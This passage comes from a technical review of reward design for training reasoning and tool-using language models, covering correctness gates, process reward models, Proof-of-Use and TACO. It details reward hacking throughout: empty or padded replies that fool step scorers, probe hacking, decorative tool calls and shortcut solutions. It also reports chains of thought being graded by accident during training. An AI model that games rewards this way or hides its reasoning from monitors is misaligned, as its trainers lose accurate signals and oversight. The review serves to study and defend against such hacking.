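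The ranking is as expected, but the differences are only two or three test problems. Three training runs with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22 problems. The researchers also tried eight other settings for the hard gate's two constants, which scored between 39.37% and 42.75%. The soft gate did as well as some of these, and the worst barely beat having no gate. Changing the constants therefore affected the score about as much as the gate did.

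The hacking rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rated 3 or higher for reasoning, so it measures hacking only indirectly. A good proof with an honest mistake near the end can get a 3, which is the highest rating the judge's instructions allow for a wrong answer.

The 0.0% for the hard gate is also hard to square with the paper's other figures. If no wrong answer had a rating above 2, and every right answer had a perfect 5, the average rating would be

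$$0.4565 \times 5 + 0.5435 \times 2 = 3.37$$

but Tu and colleagues report an average of 3.89. One possible explanation is that they counted ratings after the gate had set them to zero, which would make the rate zero by definition. The figure is therefore no evidence that the hard gate taught the model to stop writing plausible but invalid proofs.

Their setup also shows that a gate is only as reliable as its test of correctness. For proofs, that test is another model that grades the response. In a check of 20 random responses, its verdicts matched those of two of the researchers on 19.

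#### A gate on short answers

Liu, Dong and colleagues provide the most informative comparison, though it concerns response length rather than tools. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics with one reward for a right answer and another for using no more than 4,000 tokens. Writing less is much easier than solving hard problems, and in a smaller model trained the same way, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness dropped.

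Lowering the weight of the length reward did not reliably help. With the correctness weight fixed at 1, cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the larger model exceeded the limit. Only at 0.25 did it clearly begin to write more. The researchers then gated the length reward, so that only right answers could earn it. These are the results on AIME problems:

| | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
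|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, added | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, gated | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, added | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, gated | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With an added length reward, GRPO and GDPO both made the model less accurate than before training. Only GDPO with a gate made it more accurate, while still cutting most of the overlong responses. The gate raised accuracy on three of the five tests with GDPO, but only on AIME with GRPO.

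Matching a teacher's set of tools may also be easier than getting the answer right, so a tool-match reward could behave the same way. None of these studies tested a gate on set matching.

### When every attempt fails

As Verma warns, gating a hard task too strictly brings back advantage collapse. At a 5% success rate, all ten attempts at a problem fail about 60% of the time, and the gated reward is then zero for all ten.

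An added reward gives a signal, but it may not be useful. It teaches the student to call the teacher's tools on a problem where its own attempts give no evidence that those tools help. That could be a step towards solving the problem or become a habit the student keeps without understanding it.

Verma's suggestions include fine-tuning the student first, starting with easier problems and giving partial credit for answers. Partial credit works when an answer can overlap with the reference, but a calculator problem usually has one right number. Another option is to schedule the gate, leaving it partly open at first and closing it once the student sometimes succeeds. For set matching, a designer could use

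$$R = 0.7\,c + 0.3\,m\,\big[c + g\,(1-c)\big]$$

which is the added reward when g is 1 and the gated reward when g is 0. The designer would lower g from 1 to 0 during training.

GRPO makes the schedule for g less gradual than it looks. In a group where every attempt is wrong, a match earns 0.3g, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels g. The advantages are therefore ±1 whether g is 0.5 or 0.1, and they drop to zero only when g reaches 0. The schedule does take effect gradually in groups with both correct and wrong attempts.

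GDPO would not fix this by itself, since it also normalizes the match term. The designer would have to lower the 0.3 weight, which GDPO applies after normalizing. The same problem affects any schedule that fades out a process reward under GRPO, because even a tiny weight has its full effect in a unanimous group. A designer who changes the mix of rewards during training, as *Proof-of-Use* does, should check how each group's rewards are normalized.

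Some rewards and penalties should apply even when the final answer is wrong. If Choi and colleagues rewarded valid calls only when the answer was correct, a student would lose nothing by making invalid calls in an attempt that was going to fail anyway. Similarly, a penalty for excessive searching that applied only to correct answers would not discourage it in failed attempts. Verma recommends keeping rewards for format and safety, and penalties for loops, active in every attempt. Rewards for efficiency would depend on success or on progress that a program can verify, such as a form that now contains the correct values.

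### Decorative calls in right answers

Gating still rewards a decorative call when the final answer is right. The student that adds a pointless `subtract(1, 1)` in the notebook problem gains the same 0.3 under either reward. A solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, like the one with a volume of 32, would also pass the gate.

The gate does make padding riskier. Suppose the student already has the right answer, and an extra call would complete the set but might confuse it into answering wrongly. Under addition, a confused student still keeps the 0.3, so the call increases its expected reward if the chance of confusion is below 43%. Under the gate, a confused student gets nothing, so the chance must be below 30%. Neither threshold does much to deter a student that can safely ignore a calculator's output.

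A gate is weakest when right answers are easy to guess. Hu and colleagues' judge chooses between two answers, so a guess is right half the time. With their gated reward, a judge that guesses without searching earns an average of 0.5, while one that calls the right search tool, ignores the results and guesses earns an average of 0.75.

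## Rewards for the reasoning steps themselves

A correctness gate limits which attempts can earn a tool-match reward, but the reward itself still depends only on a list of tools. A process reward model evaluates the reasoning more directly, because it is trained to read a solution and score each step. In principle, it could catch the earlier solution that treated a solid as a flat square and still reached the correct volume of 32, since that step is wrong whatever the final answer. But its scores are a neural network's predictions, so a student can learn to write unsound steps that score well.

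### Where the step labels come from

A process reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, replaced its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to tell correct steps from incorrect ones. Other developers keep the original final layer and use the probability the model gives to a token meaning "no error" (*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, 2025). Either way, training requires many labelled steps.

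The first labels for reasoning steps came from people. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) distinguished final-answer error, how often the answer is wrong, from trace error, how often the reasoning is wrong. Feedback on answers alone was enough to get a low final-answer error and needed fewer labels, but a low trace error required feedback on the steps or an approximation of it. Uesato and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding outcomes when a reliable and complete test of the outcome exists, and rewarding the process otherwise.

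In 2023, Lightman and colleagues had people check each step of solutions to mathematics problems, producing the PRM800K dataset. They used the labels to train a verifier, a model that judges candidate solutions. According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), this raised performance by about 8% compared with a verifier trained only on whether final answers were right, but the labelling took a lot of work.

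Math-Shepherd, also from 2023, removed the need for human labels. It estimates a step's quality from how often sampled continuations reach the right answer, as *LeanPRM* (2026) explains. Suppose a student starts the notebook problem with "48 × 37 = 1,776". If a model finishes the solution eight times from that point and reaches 224 seven times, the step gets a label of 7/8. If the student had written 1,676, perhaps one continuation in eight would correct the mistake, for a label of 1/8.

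These labels measure how likely the model is to reach the right answer from a given step, which is not quite the same as whether the step is correct. A correct first step on a hard problem can get a low label because the model fails later, and an empty remark on an easy problem can get a high label because the model would have solved it anyway. A continuation that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning also counts as a success, a weakness these labels share with the correctness reward.

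Later work made the labels easier to collect or the judgments more detailed. OmegaPRM used tree search to collect more continuation labels, and GenPRM had the reward model write an explanation before its verdict. *LeanPRM* gets its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. For models that search, *PRO-Step* (2026) also checks whether the passages the model found support each step, because a step may follow logically from earlier ones without that support.

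*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding that existing process reward models typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in two standard collections, GSM8K and MATH. They also did worse than ordinary language models asked to critique each step.

### Turning step scores into one score

To compare whole solutions, a designer has to combine the step scores. Take a solution whose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, where the low score marks a mistake. The student could add five filler steps at the end, such as "Let us check that this is consistent", each scoring 0.9. Here is how five common rules score the two versions, and a sound solution with three steps at 0.9:

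| | Sound | Flawed | Flawed, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.7 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The sum gives the padded mistake more than twice the reward of the sound solution. Scoring only the last step gives the two equal rewards. The product penalizes every added step, good or bad, so a sound solution with ten steps scored 0.9 each would get only 0.35.

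For the mean, Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, give a formula for the effect of filler. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r̄, and the student adds m steps with an average of ū, the mean changes by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar{u} - \bar{r})$$

so filler helps whenever it scores above the solution's current average. Adding steps can never raise the minimum. A student could still raise it by rewriting the lowest-scoring step, or by leaving that step out.

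### Ranking answers and training on the score

A process reward model can rank finished answers or supply the reward for training. Ranking has been the more successful use. Cheng and colleagues tested their process reward model on 1,024 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On MATH, a single answer was right 42.4% of the time, the most common answer 57.4%, and the answer their model ranked highest 62.6%. On the easier GSM8K, the figures were 83.9%, 89.7% and 91.6%.

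As with tool matching, selecting among finished attempts is safer than training on the score, because only training makes overrated steps more common.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, lists process reward models among its developers' unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human ones don't scale. Finally, the developers write that a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more computation and complicates training. They still found such models good at reranking answers and guiding a search, but judged the benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. They report no figures for these attempts, and add that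 their failures don't prove the approach cannot work.

### Why the sum fails in training

Cheng and colleagues traced much of the trouble to the way rewards are added up. In standard reinforcement learning, a step's credit is its own reward plus all later rewards, which are often discounted. In one of their examples, a model had to rotate a complex number around a point. Its first three steps only set out a plan, and the next six did the calculation and got it wrong.

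With the sum, the three planning steps received credits of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while the six calculation steps received between −0.17 and −1.24. An update based on these numbers makes planning more likely and calculating less likely, so a student can learn to announce a solution without producing one.

Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, bases credit on the minimum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. To do this without rewriting the training code, they multiply each step's score by a weight that is larger for lower scores:

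$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

As T approaches zero, only the worst step keeps its score, and the sum of the new scores approaches the minimum original score. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the flawed solution in the table totals 0.201, and adding five filler steps raises the total only to 0.204. In the rotation example, where T = 1, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step received the most negative credit.

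They then trained three students on about 8,000 problems from MATH. With the sum, training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training was stable for more than 200 steps. These are the average scores with the minimum, in percent:

| | Untrained | Correctness only | Step scores only | Both |
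|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |

(For the last model with step scores only, the paper prints an average of 49.3, but the five scores it lists average 48.3.)

Step scores alone did about as well as a correctness reward, and the students needed only about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on one of the tests. Combining the two worked best for all three students, even though only a tenth of the problems came with a correct answer. The size of the gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less certain because nearly all of it comes from one competition set, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, or nine more problems out of 40.

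The table shows the best version saved during each run, not what happened later. With step scores alone, hacking still set in at around training step 270: correctness fell sharply while the step scores rose. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that used only step scores. The student had learned to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening remark couldn't take into account that no solution followed.

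A different hack arose because the original method of computing advantages penalized solutions with many steps. The student learned to put everything into one huge step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps separately. Changing the calculation fixed this. Adding correctness rewards on a tenth of the problems prevented the collapse into empty replies during the run.

The correctness reward also failed. In a run that used both rewards, with the step scores doubled, some very long, repetitive responses passed the answer check at training step 361. The process reward model didn't flag them either, and within five updates the student was repeating itself so much that training collapsed.

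### Training on hard problems with step scores alone

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) deliberately used only step scores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on 2024 AIME problems using GRPO, once with a small process reward model from Skywork and once with a larger one from Qwen.

When the reward was the score Skywork's model gave the final step, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3–4%. When the reward was the lowest score Qwen's model gave any step, it reached a perfect 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The student had learned to answer every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high.

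These runs show that the reward can be nearly perfect when the student has learned nothing useful. They don't show that step scores ruin a capable student, since this one could hardly solve any of the problems to begin with. The difficulty of the problems may explain why the minimum failed so much sooner than it did for Cheng and colleagues. Almost any real attempt at a problem far beyond the student's ability contains a wrong step, so saying nothing is the safest way to keep the minimum high, but on problems the student can sometimes solve, a real solution can score just as well. The two teams also used different reward models, so this is a guess.

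Tiwari and colleagues had solutions reworded without changing the mathematics to see how much of the reward depended on style. On new problems, Skywork's model gave the untrained student an average reward of 0.246 and the trained student 0.641. Rewording the trained student's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from the wording. The other 57% remained, but accuracy in training was so low that this part of the gain may have little to do with better mathematics.

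They also tested 7-billion-parameter versions of both reward models on solutions they had altered. Changing the numbers in the question, so that the solution no longer fitted it, lowered the average score by 0.85 for Qwen and 0.45 for Skywork. But deleting the question lowered it by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. A reward model whose score barely changes when the question is missing is mostly measuring whether the text looks like sound mathematics.

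### Scores that move when correctness doesn't

Filler, reordering and confident phrasing don't make a solution any more correct, so they shouldn't raise its score. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, tested this on 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. About half contained a mistake that the researchers had inserted on purpose. They added redundant steps, changed the order of steps that didn't depend on each other, or added words such as "clearly". This table shows how often each change raised a solution's score by more than a tenth of its original value:

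| | Extra steps | New order | Confident words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Skywork-PRM | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| RLHFlow-PRM | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

The scores from RLHFlow's model, which looks the most robust, had a correlation of only 0.10 with correctness to begin with, compared with 0.38 to 0.43 for the others. The threshold is also relative, so a solution would count if its score rose from 0.01 to 0.012. A large percentage in the table therefore doesn't always mean a large change in reward.

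A score can also become less informative without going up. Extra steps slightly lowered Math-Shepherd's average score, but they also reduced its correlation with correctness from 0.38 to 0.25. The researchers also asked an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model to judge the steps. It was slightly less accurate than most of the process reward models, with a correlation of 0.34, but none of the three changes lowered its correlation by more than 0.014.

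Shihab and Afrin looked for more harmful edits by taking correct solutions, changing the final answer to a wrong one, and searching for added text that would still raise the score. On 107 GSM8K problems, they found 44 such edits against Qwen's model when they averaged the step scores, affecting about 17% of the problems. The largest increase was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. They found one such edit when they used the minimum step score instead of the average.

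The minimum's advantage was less clear on harder problems. On 82 problems from MATH, 41 edits succeeded under averaging and 19 under the minimum. But the largest gain under the minimum was only 0.02, compared with 0.23 under averaging. Even small gains could matter in training, since GRPO magnifies small differences when all attempts in a group score nearly the same.

Simple edits could raise the score. In a separate test, all 47 successful edits used padding, and even padding with no content worked. Changing the answer and corrupting the reasoning never raised the score unless the researchers also added text.

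#### Repairs

One response is to train the process reward model on the tricks that fool it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets this up as a game in which one model turns correct steps into incorrect ones and the reward model learns to spot them. Shihab and Afrin more simply fine-tuned Qwen's model on the edits they had found. A fresh search for edits then succeeded on 4% to 7% of new problems instead of 15%. The worst remaining edit still raised the score by about 0.2, down from 0.33. They fine-tuned on only one type of edit, so it is unknown whether this would help against other tricks.

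Another response is to rely less on learned scores. *VeriGate* (2026) calls it problematic to use them naively as the main reward, and gates them with a verifier. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces them, where possible, with programmatic checks. These can confirm, for example, that a step's output has the required type, but not that the step was a good idea.

### Right answers reached by wrong methods

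Models often reach correct answers by poor methods, especially on hard problems. This is the best argument against rewarding only correct answers, which a designer might prefer to do because a process reward model can be fooled in so many ways. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied how often models reach correct answers by poor methods in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They looked for solutions that replaced an essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory and checking only that it fits, or trying numbers until one works. They did not count a solution merely because it differed from the reference, and they allowed a full search when that was an accepted method.

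Experts with PhDs labelled 300 solutions and judged that 35.2% relied on a shortcut. The researchers then used these labels to calibrate a panel of three language models, which decided by majority vote without access to the correct answers. No model judged its own solutions. The panel examined 3,528 solutions, written by eleven models, to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. A separate set of textbook problems served as a control.

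The panel found shortcuts in 2.2% of solutions to the textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems, and 37.4% of those to the exam questions, including solutions with wrong answers. A reward based only on correctness would have given full credit to every correct answer that relied on a shortcut. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the share that did so ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, an older and weaker model, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.7%.

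Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed 39% of the shortcuts that experts had found and wrongly flagged only 17% of clean solutions. But when shortcuts are uncommon, there are many more clean solutions to flag by mistake. At those error rates, the panel would overcount whenever the true share of solutions with shortcuts is below about 30%. The panel flagged only 2.2% of the textbook solutions, so its false alarms must be rarer on easy problems, but the lower figures for individual models could still be too high.

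Experts could also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the product's sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until it found six primes that gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the check proves that the answer is right, and many designers would be happy to reward that solution.

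The researchers also told three strong models to avoid shortcuts and to say so when they could not solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, overall accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined to answer 22.5% of the problems. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell much less, from 34.7% to 31.3%. So most of the lost accuracy came from answers the panel considered poorly supported.

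This is a good reason to care about the process, but a weaker one to use a process reward model. As Ren and colleagues point out, each step of a shortcut can be valid. A student that tries ten candidates and checks each one correctly has made no mistake for a step scorer to find. Its solution lacks an argument that rules out the other candidates, and noticing that requires judging the solution as a whole. Their panel judged whole solutions, but agreed with the experts only 75.4% of the time, which would leave a student plenty of errors to exploit in training.

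### Rewarding the text of the reasoning

A process reward model scores the steps a student writes, but the student may have reached its answer another way. A student might have memorized the answer to the notebook problem, 224, from its training data and then write two correct lines of arithmetic leading to it. Both steps would deserve a high score even though they didn't help produce the answer. Rewards that depend on the text can also make written reasoning a less informative record of how a model reached its answer.

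For that reason, some AI companies try not to reward the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but have done so by accident. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had been able to see the chain of thought. These graders were language models that scored transcripts, and their scores influenced the reward. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect such cases and ran it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis. Its *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

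OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. A measure of how well an observer can detect a model's behavior from its reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no change in that measure, but it did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, the company deliberately rewarded reasoning, usually on more samples than the accident had affected, and the properties it measured did not change.

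Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern raised by the accident. Its main reservation is about small effects. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their instructions differed slightly. That comparison could miss a difference in 1% of cases, and over a very large training run, weak but consistent pressure might still train a model to leave something out.

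Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These accidents involved general graders, and neither company was trying to reward good reasoning steps. A process reward model deliberately applies the same kind of pressure to every attempt, usually much more strongly.

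### Tool logs and written reasoning

A log of tool calls is harder to fake than written reasoning. Software outside the student model runs each call and records the result, so the student can't get credit for a multiplication it never requested or change the calculator's answer. But it can still make calls that don't help it solve the problem, and the log doesn't record why it made them.

The student can give those reasons in its written reasoning, explaining that the notebooks cost 1,776 pence and that the change is what remains of 2,000. But because the student writes the explanation itself, it can improve the explanation without improving the method behind it.

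A designer can use the log to check part of the text. If the student writes that the calculator returned 1,676, a simple program can find that this contradicts the recorded 1,776. The program can also look for results that never appear again, which would catch the earlier student that asked the calculator for 48 × 37 and then carried on with its own wrong figure. These checks are exact, and a student cannot get around them by writing more fluently.

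A student can get around these rewards by copying tool results into its reasoning. The earlier student that worked out 224 before making its calls could quote both results correctly and present them as the basis for its answer. The text would then match the log, and a process reward model would have no mistake to find. To learn whether the results affected the answer, a researcher would have to change what the calculator returns and see whether the answer changes.

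## Testing whether a tool's result was used

A researcher could test a student on the notebook problem by making the calculator return 1,746 for 48 × 37 instead of 1,776. A student that relies on the calculator will subtract 1,746 from 2,000 and answer 254, while one that had already worked out the change will probably still answer 224.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) explain why such a test is necessary in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. They studied models that crop and enlarge parts of an image before answering a question about it. A model's trajectory can look the same whether the content of the tool's result affects the answer, the act of calling the tool makes the model more confident in a guess it already had, or the call has no effect because the model answers directly from the question.

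The repairs below all compare what a model does with a tool's result and what it does without it, or with a different one.

### How Proof-of-Use works

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) build this comparison into training in *Proof-of-Use*. They train agents to answer factual questions using web search, a page reader, a document collection and a knowledge graph. They define tool-call hacking as an agent earning a high reward for correct format and right answers while its reasoning and actions do not causally depend on what the tools return.

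They describe two signs of it. The agent may settle on one tool for every question, or its reasoning may stay the same when the results change. Only the second fits the definition directly, since an agent that always searches the web may still read what it finds.

Proof-of-Use gives every item of evidence an identifying number. After each tool result, and before reasoning further, the agent must state whether the result was helpful and, if so, cite the numbers of the items it found useful.

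The citation reward for a step is +1 if the statement is in the right format, the cited numbers exist, and the agent cites something if and only if it says the result was helpful. Otherwise it is −1. The training program averages this reward over the steps. An agent could earn the maximum reward by calling every result helpful and citing the first item each time.

The next reward makes that strategy less attractive. The program picks one step at random and swaps some of the evidence. If the agent had said "yes, helpful", the program replaces the cited items with text on an unrelated topic. If the agent had said "no", it replaces one item with a relevant-looking passage written by a language model. Let q be the probability that the agent says "yes" to the real evidence, and q′ the probability after the swap. The reward is

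$$R_{\text{swap}} = \begin{cases} q - q' & \text{if the agent had said yes} \\ q' - q & \text{if the agent had said no} \end{cases}$$

An agent whose probability of "yes" falls from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7. One that says "yes" to everything earns about 0.

The last part of the reward concerns the answer. A judge model scores from 0 to 1 how well the cited evidence supports it, and another score measures whether it is correct. The program mixes the two:

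$$R_{\text{answer}} = \alpha\,R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{correct}} \qquad\qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\tau-\bar{c})}}$$

Here c̄ is a running average of the agent's correctness, τ is a threshold and κ sets how sharply the weight shifts. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, support has a weight of 0.88 when the agent is right 30% of the time and 0.12 when it is right 70% of the time. Support is meant to give a weak agent something to learn from, and the weight moves to correctness as the agent improves.

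The full reward is the average of the citation, swap and answer terms, or −1 if the format is invalid. The shift towards correctness therefore affects only a third of the total, and a wrong answer can still earn the other two terms. Late in training, with α at 0.12, an unsupported wrong answer could earn 0.57 if its citations were valid and its swap reward was 0.7. A right answer given from memory, without any search, would earn only about 0.29. A right answer with good citations earns the most.

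None of these terms tests whether the answer depends on the evidence. The swap changes only the agent's verdict on whether a result is helpful. An agent could learn to recognize and cite relevant passages, then give an answer it already remembered. If the passages contained the same answer, the agent would also get a high support score.

### What Proof-of-Use achieved

Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on trajectories from GPT-5 and then trained it with these rewards. Their main baseline was DeepResearcher, an agent trained only for format and correct answers, which they retrained with the same tools. On 2Wiki, a set of questions that require several facts, a judge model gave Proof-of-Use 78.0 and the retrained baseline 67.4. Proof-of-Use also led on the other six sets, by 4 to 9 points. It led on all seven when scored by word overlap with the reference answers,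 which doesn't rely on a judge, but by less than a point on one.

Fine-tuning alone does not explain the lead, since the fine-tuned model scored only 41.9 on 2Wiki. But no baseline combined the same fine-tuning with an ordinary correctness reward, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from the new rewards.

On BioASQ, a test of biomedical questions, the agents had a search tool they had not seen in training. When Ma and colleagues added an irrelevant tool as well, Proof-of-Use's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, and DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. They used the original DeepResearcher rather than the version retrained with the same tools as Proof-of-Use, so the two agents also differed in the tools they had trained with. Resisting a useless tool is evidence, though only indirect, that an agent uses the results of useful ones.

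The ablations suggest that the design helps training. Swapping evidence at two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved final performance. With a fixed average of support and correctness, the model learned more slowly and ended with lower performance than with the shifting mixture. Without the support score, training was unstable and often collapsed. But these comparisons measured performance, not whether the answers came to depend more on the evidence.

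The most direct test replaced the text of a tool's result with the word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information, while Proof-of-Use marked the result as unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues say they saw this contrast consistently, but they print one example and give no count. The test also closely resembles the swaps used to train Proof-of-Use.

### Are calculators easier to check?

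Ma and colleagues limit their method to retrieval tools. They argue that an agent uses the output of a mathematical tool directly as its answer, and that failures usually show up as wrong values or error messages. With retrieval, an agent can meet every formal requirement without relying on what it found.

This argument fails when a student calls a calculator after it already knows the answer. The earlier student, for example, worked out 224 before calling any tools. Its calls produced no wrong values or error messages, but it did not need the results. This is the same problem as with retrieval.

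This case is also realistic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes "confirmatory tool usage", in which Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the model Choi and colleagues used as their teacher, runs Python to verify its own reasoning rather than to solve the problem.

Calculator use is also easier to check because a program can work out in advance what answer a result should lead to. If the calculator returns 1,746, for example, a student relying on it should answer 254. It is much harder to predict what an agent should answer after reading a different web page.

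### TACO: the answer before and after a call

Instead of swapping a result, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, compare the model's answers before and after a tool call. Their models write code to crop an image or do a calculation. The training program cuts the attempt off just before the call and forces the model to answer. It does this again after the model has seen the result and reasoned about it. Each answer scores +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if there is none, and the value of the call is

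$$\Delta = r(\text{answer after}) - r(\text{answer before})$$

Here are four made-up attempts at the notebook problem, treating the student's calls together as one:

| | Before | After | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies wrongly, then uses the calculator | 324 | 224 | +2 |
| Has already worked out the answer | 224 | 224 | 0 |
| Is right at first, then misreads a result | 224 | 324 | −2 |
| Misunderstands the problem throughout | 1040 | 1040 | 0 |

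The value also determines which parts of the attempt get credit or blame for the final answer. If the student was already right, the reasoning before the call gets the credit and the call gets none. If the call turned a right answer into a wrong one, the earlier reasoning gets no blame. If the answer was wrong both before and after the call, the call gets no blame, so that the student keeps trying tools on hard problems.

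Feng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. It averaged 68.1% on twelve tests, compared with 63.7% for the next-best model of similar size that used visual tools, and it took less time per question. The other models had different training data, so the ablations are a fairer test of the method. On five of the tests, the full method averaged 72.0%, compared with 70.0% without the rule for assigning credit.

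#### Probe hacking

If the designer directly rewards a forced answer, or probe, the student can easily exploit the reward by writing its answer early for the probe to copy. Feng and colleagues call this probe hacking. When they rewarded the sum of the two scores instead of the difference, the average fell to 67.5%. The student improved fastest at first, then stalled and finished below one trained with ordinary GRPO.

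Taking the difference removes the incentive. If the student writes 224 before the call, both scores rise by the same amount and the value stays at 0.

The evidence that the student was hacking the probes is circumstantial. The curve that rose early shows the reward for final answers, and writing an answer early should not by itself raise that reward. Feng and colleagues do not report how often the student wrote its answers early.

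Another weakness of their defence is that a student can gain by making its answer worse before the call, though not by improving it. Suppose a student that could easily work out 224 writes "the change is about 300 pence", calls the calculator, and then answers 224. The call earns +2. The student can also earn this without writing anything false, by putting off its reasoning until after the call. It could call `subtract(1, 1)` at the start, work out 224 without help, and get the same +2 for a call whose result it never used.

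Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the value measures the whole branch of the attempt that begins with the call, including the reasoning after it. They say their method suits attempts with a single call and tasks with checkable answers. When an attempt has several calls, a useless call shares the credit of a useful one.

#### Separating the call from its result

Wang, Peng and colleagues show how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. They gave a model multiple-choice questions about small details in large images and measured the gap between the probability it gave the right option and the highest probability it gave any wrong option. They compared this gap before any crop, after the real crop, and after an irrelevant crop from elsewhere in the image.

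For the model DeepEyes, the gap rose by an average of 0.412 after the real crop and 0.359 after the irrelevant one, so about 87% of the apparent benefit didn't depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 0.200 and 0.001, so almost all of the average benefit came from the crop's content. Comparing the gap only before and after the real crop would have made DeepEyes's crops look about twice as useful as Qwen's.

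### An audit for a tool-match reward

A designer who rewards set matching can test a trained student with the same kind of swap. The numbers in the following audit are made up, because no one appears to have run it on Choi and colleagues' students.

1. Choose 200 attempts at random in which the student matched the teacher's tools and got the right answer.
2. In each attempt, choose one call at random and replace its result with a plausible wrong number.
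3. Let the student continue from that point, with the calculator working normally.
4. Do the same again with the true result, as a control.
5. Count how many answers change in each version.

The control matters because a student that picks tokens at random may change its answer anyway. The 200 attempts were also chosen because they were right, so some reruns will be wrong by chance.

If 30 answers change with a false result and none change in the control, the false results changed 15% of the answers, with a margin of error of about 5 points. For most calls, a false result did not alter the answer. If 20 answers had also changed in the control, the false results would account for only about 10 of the 30 changes, and there would be little evidence that the student depended on its calls.

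If 170 answers change and few do in the control, the student usually relies on the calculator. The designer can also check whether the new answers follow from the false numbers, as 254 does in the notebook problem. If they do, the student used the results as intended; otherwise, the false results may only have disrupted its reasoning.

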